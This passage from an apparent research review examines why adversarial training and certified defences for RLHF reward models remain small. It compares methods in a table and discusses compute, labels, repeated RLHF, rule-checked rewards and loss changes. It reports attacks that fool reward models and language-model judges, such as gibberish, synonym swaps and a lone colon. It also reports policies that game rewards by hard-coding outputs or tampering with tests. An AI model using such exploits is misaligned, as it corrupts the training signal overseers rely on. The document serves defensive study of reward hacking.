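| Tamber and colleagues, combined training | 8 billion | 8 billion | Annotators had already rejected it | Characters, words, tokens or an added sentence | Yes | Part of a 36 GPU-hour run (3 billion) |
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues, RRM | None | 9 billion | It answers another prompt | No attacker | No, only DPO | Several times as many training pairs |
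| Pathmanathan and Huang, REFORM | 14 billion | 14 billion | A model trained to write bad responses wrote it | Each next token, from the five likeliest | Yes, with early stopping | A search and a second reward-model run |
| Kirchner and colleagues, prover–verifier game | Size unpublished | Size unpublished | Its final answer is wrong | The whole solution | Yes | A new prover every round |
| Juneja and colleagues, process reward model | 13 billion | 13 billion | A program compares it with a worked solution | One step | Yes | 72 GPU-hours, against 60 for a rival method |
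| Beigi and colleagues, Auditor | About 8 billion (inferred from its features) | Unchanged, with a detector added | Its features move in an unusual direction | The whole response | Yes | About 576 GPU-hours |
| Ono and colleagues, SignCert-PO | 3 billion | Unchanged | The method uses no labels | The weights of the linear head | Yes | Almost none |
| Liu and colleagues, HARVE | 20 billion | 20 billion | It contains a deliberately added flaw | Nothing, since the pairs are fixed | No | No training |

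The GPU-hours come from different chips, so they show only rough magnitudes, but the table is still useful for testing the usual explanations for why these methods have stayed small. For example, an explanation based on labels should not apply where labels are free.

### Distance, labels and discrete text

Image defences rely on the fact that a small enough change to an image almost never changes its correct label, but changing even one word of a text can change its correct score. Tamber and colleagues counted any single edit that raised the score as a failure. When the new word came from a masked language model, failure rates stayed high even after combined training. But many of those words may have suited the context, in which case a slightly higher score was reasonable.

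The lack of a suitable distance between responses largely explains why certificates have barely carried over to reward models. A guarantee that covers six changed words is of little use against a policy that writes all 200 words of a response, and SignCert-PO avoids the problem only by certifying against changes to the reward model's linear head instead of the text. But the lack of a distance doesn't explain why adversarial training has stayed small, because Adv-RM sets no limit on how much a response may change, and policies still trained for longer against its hardened reward models.

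Missing labels are a more serious obstacle for adversarial training. Every method in the table that trains on bad responses needs a substitute for human judgement, and each substitute limits which failures the method can use. But missing labels can't be the whole explanation, because labels are easy to get in mathematics, and the largest adversarially trained process reward model of known size still has only 13 billion parameters.

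Wrong labels may also be less of an obstacle than they seem. Bukharin and colleagues rejected human grading as too expensive and difficult, which makes sense while an attacker is training, because every response it writes needs a reward. But they added only about 1,000 attacks to the reward model's data, and at five minutes per pair, people could check them all in about 83 hours. That would catch many of the wrong labels, which may affect about a fifth of the attacks on the largest model.

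The discreteness of text explains even less of the methods' limited adoption. It rules out adding Gaussian noise directly to words, and it probably contributed to PGD's weak results on embeddings. But attackers no longer need a continuous input. The gibberish attack succeeded using only the reward model's scores, so finding bad text that scores well is now fairly easy.

### Compute explains the experiments better than the lack of adoption

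Adv-RM triples the compute of a small RLHF run, adding 448 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extra compute would cost about $900, which a large developer could easily afford.

The multiplier might also fall as the reward model gets larger, because the attacker doesn't have to grow with it. Bukharin and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter attacker against the 340-billion-parameter reward model. If the compute for training a reward model grows in proportion to its parameters, retraining that model twice would take about 2,700 GPU-hours and cost roughly $5,400 at the same price. This estimate leaves out the compute the large model would need to score the attacker's responses, which could be considerable. Even so, compute alone seems unlikely to stop a company that can train a model of that size.

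Compute is probably not the main obstacle. If it were, developers should have adopted the methods that need the least compute first, and there is no public sign that they have. HARVE needs no training, and SignCert-PO adds almost no time to ordinary reinforcement learning. By comparison, BSPO and AdvPO made each step about 32% and 45% longer, respectively, for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

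Compute helps explain why the published experiments are small. A university group that wants to compare five defences at three strengths has to keep its models small. Tamber and colleagues used models of at most 3 billion parameters for most of their work so that they could test many training strengths and attack budgets. They used at most four GPUs per training run, and for the 8-billion-parameter reward model they reused the training strengths they had tuned on the smaller one.

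Staff time may matter more to a developer than GPU-hours. To use Adv-RM, a developer has to find a suitable second reward model, choose the weight λ, set up a filter for the attacks and decide when to stop, then repeat the whole process for each new reward model. This is a plausible reason for not using it, but none of these studies measures how much staff time it takes.

### Defences that don't transfer, and tests that don't agree

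The evidence suggests that one round of hardening often doesn't give the lasting protection that might persuade a developer to accept that work. Adv-RM's attacks on one Nemotron reward model failed on the other, combined training barely helped against a kind of word swap it hadn't included, and an Auditor trained on sycophancy missed much of the gaming of coding tasks. Attacks collected for one reward model may therefore be useless for its successor.

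Developers can't assume that a larger reward model will need less protection. Among the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models that Tamber and colleagues attacked, injected sentences succeeded more often as model size increased.

It is also hard to tell whether a defence has worked. Image researchers share a dataset, a limit on how much an attack may change an image, and a standard set of attacks, so they can check each other's results. Bukharin and colleagues argue that the only known reliable measure for a reward model is how long a policy can train against it before reward hacking begins. Measuring this requires a full training run, and then people have to judge whether the policy has got worse, and may miss small declines.

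Their own results depend heavily on how attacks are scored. In the gold-model experiment, swapping words for synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts under the looser rule and on none under the strict one. Against the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, the same kind of attack succeeded 2% of the time according to Llama 405B, about 20% according to people and 56% according to DeepSeek-R1, so a developer could call that reward model robust or vulnerable depending on the judge.

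Groups also tend to test their defences against their own attacks. Tamber and colleagues point out that nobody had tested the Adv-RM reward models against standard text attacks, but they did not run those tests either. One exception is the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, which found that Adv-RM reduced bad behaviour little more than a plain ensemble did.

The evidence for both problems is good, but the claim that they have discouraged developers is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a company has little reason to add a complicated step to its training if nobody can show that it will still help with the next model.

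### Small gains and a changing target

The benefits have also been modest where ordinary RLHF already worked. Adv-RM helped mainly late in training, and combined training improved policies only slightly. A developer who stops training early and has people check the policy regularly may see little to gain from these methods.

Ono and colleagues found that SignCert-PO's advantage narrowed as the policy and reward model grew. They think small reward models become inaccurate sooner during training and so need more protection. If so, developers would gain less at larger sizes than the results at 1 billion parameters suggest.

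NVIDIA's experience with Nemotron 3 Ultra suggests the opposite, since its more capable policies increasingly exploited the reward model. The two findings are compatible if exploitation depends on the policy's ability relative to the reward model's. Ono and colleagues usually used a policy and reward model of the same size, so increasing the size improved both. NVIDIA saw the worst problems when the reward model was weaker than the policy. The one SignCert-PO run with a much larger policy doesn't settle the question, because ordinary training worked well there too.

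Reward models have also changed. SignCert-PO and HARVE both need a linear head, but NVIDIA's newer reward models write out their reasoning before judging a response, so neither method applies directly. An Adv-RM attacker could still use the final scores, but each score would take longer to produce. This mismatch could explain why NVIDIA's later reports don't mention Adv-RM, which its own researchers invented, but the company hasn't given a reason.

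### Fresh preferences as adversarial training

One could argue that developers are not missing anything, because they have been doing adversarial training for years under another name. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models and policies about once a week, using new human judgements of its latest models' responses.

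The steps match those of adversarial training closely:

1. Train a policy against the current reward model, so that it moves toward responses the reward model overrates.
2. Ask people to compare the policy's new responses.
3. Add their choices to the data and retrain the reward model.
4. Train the policy again.

In repeated RLHF, the policy acts as the attacker and people provide the labels. This requires no limit on how far an attack can be from an original example, and every attack is one that training produced. NVIDIA recently used this approach for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

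This is probably the best argument that little is missing. It also explains the small results of some academic defences, which compete with a simple practice developers already use. The experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues retrained a verifier on a policy's exploits also supports the argument, at least in mathematics.

However, the practice requires people to judge new responses in every cycle. The main Pythia experiment by Ono and colleagues used 116,000 preference pairs labelled by a gold model. If people labelled a tenth of those pairs instead, at five minutes each, the work would take nearly 1,000 hours per cycle. Checking Adv-RM's 1,000 attacks would take less than a tenth of that time, but they would cover a narrower range of failures.

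An ordinary policy is also a weak attacker. In the Adv-RM experiments, even an over-trained policy rarely wrote responses as bad as the dedicated attacker's. Fresh preferences should therefore correct common, mild failures but miss many rare, severe ones. That may be the right priority for RLHF, since the policy gains most from errors it can exploit often. It is less suitable when the reward model also filters outside data, because someone might plant a rare exploit there on purpose.

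People can also be fooled. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* reviews research on sycophancy and persuasion, which found that reward models can favour responses that merely look correct to people. If annotators prefer a persuasive wrong answer, retraining on their choices reinforces the error. More rounds of retraining won't help unless the annotators get more time, better tools or outside evidence.

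### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can remove the learned reward model. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run generated code against tests. The policy then can't gain reward through flattery or attractive formatting, because neither affects the result. DeepSeek took this approach when training its R1 model on reasoning tasks. The company explained in its 2025 report that neural reward models may suffer from reward hacking during large-scale training, and that retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process.

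That explanation is unusually direct evidence about a developer's choice. DeepSeek knew that a learned reward model could be retrained, and avoided that work where a rule could supply the reward. DeepSeek's explanation suggests that rule-checked rewards have reduced demand for hardened reward models in the tasks where labels for adversarial training would have been easiest to get.

Rule-checked rewards don't work for every task, because no program can check whether a story is moving or whether advice is tactful. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* notes that open-ended tasks such as creative writing use a learned reward model instead of a rule. Rule-checked rewards therefore leave the problem unsolved in the tasks where adversarial examples are hardest to label.

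Policies can also exploit the checkers, for example by hard-coding outputs or tampering with tests, as in the coding tasks that Beigi and colleagues used. A developer can hide the tests and stop the policy from editing them, but the policy can still exploit any case the tests don't cover.

Some checkers are language models, because a fixed rule may not recognise the same answer in a different form. Like reward models, these checkers can be fooled. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* describes earlier attacks that fooled model-based verifiers with empty characters and malformed tokens, and others that got high scores from language-model judges by adding the word "Solution" or a single colon.

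A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Juneja and colleagues describe a solver that had to find the value of a fraction whose top and bottom both approach zero at x = 1. The solver cancelled the common factor and got the expected answer. Cancelling is valid when finding a limit, but at x = 1 itself it means dividing by zero. Their process reward model flagged the step, but the rival model accepted it, and a check of only the final answer would have rewarded the solution.

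The Gemma policy also improved more with the hardened process reward model than with a reward for correct final answers. So a robust learned reward can be useful even where a program can check the answer, partly because it gives feedback on every step.

### A cheaper change to the loss

Developers may also get more robust reward models without adversarial examples. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces over-optimisation mainly to hidden-state norms that vary too much between responses. These norms are the magnitudes of the vectors that a reward model produces just before its score.

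The linear head shows why this matters. Ignoring the constant, the score is

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos(angle between w and h)

where w is the head's weights and h the response's features. Suppose w has length 1 and two responses have the same cosine of 0.5. If their features have lengths 4 and 20, they score 2 and 10, although their features point in equally favourable directions. The ordinary loss can encourage such growth. Widening the gap between a correctly ranked pair from 3 to 6 reduces the loss from about 0.049 to 0.002, and longer features are one way to do it.

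Hong and colleagues add a loss term that pushes the sum of the scores in each training batch toward zero. For example, scores of 1.0, −0.5, 0.5 and 7.0 add up to 8, so the term would penalise the outlier. The ordinary loss wouldn't, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores in each pair. The method needs no attacker, second reward model or new labels.

It improved robustness on unseen inputs in four tests of over-optimisation. With high-quality data, the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward models beat the best other models of that size by more than 5% on complex preference tasks. A policy trained against them produced responses that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. These headline results are better than those of most adversarial methods, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

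The new term doesn't guarantee small scores. A batch with scores of 7 and −7 also sums to zero, so the benefit depends on what the reward model learns in practice. Unseen inputs also differ from inputs that an attacker has chosen to exploit the model. If annotators consistently prefer a bad habit, centring the scores gives the reward model no new information about it. The result still weakens the case for resource-intensive adversarial training, because any such method should now have to beat this simple change under the same attack and length of policy training.

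### What developers have and haven't disclosed

Public reports give an incomplete picture of what companies do. NVIDIA's repeated RLHF runs amount to hardening in a broad sense. DeepSeek has disclosed that it instead limited exposure to preference-based rewards. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

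Both companies therefore treated reward hacking as a practical problem, and neither presented a dedicated attacker as its solution. This is some evidence that developers prefer simpler measures, but we can infer little from it about companies that publish less. A company could regularly train attackers against its reward models without mentioning it in a technical report. It might keep this quiet because a published list of exploits would help anyone trying to plant high-scoring text in its training data.

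The table therefore lists only the model sizes that researchers have reported publicly. It suggests that nobody has published an adversarially trained reward model with hundreds of billions of parameters and tested it under a strong new attack, but someone may have built one without publishing it.
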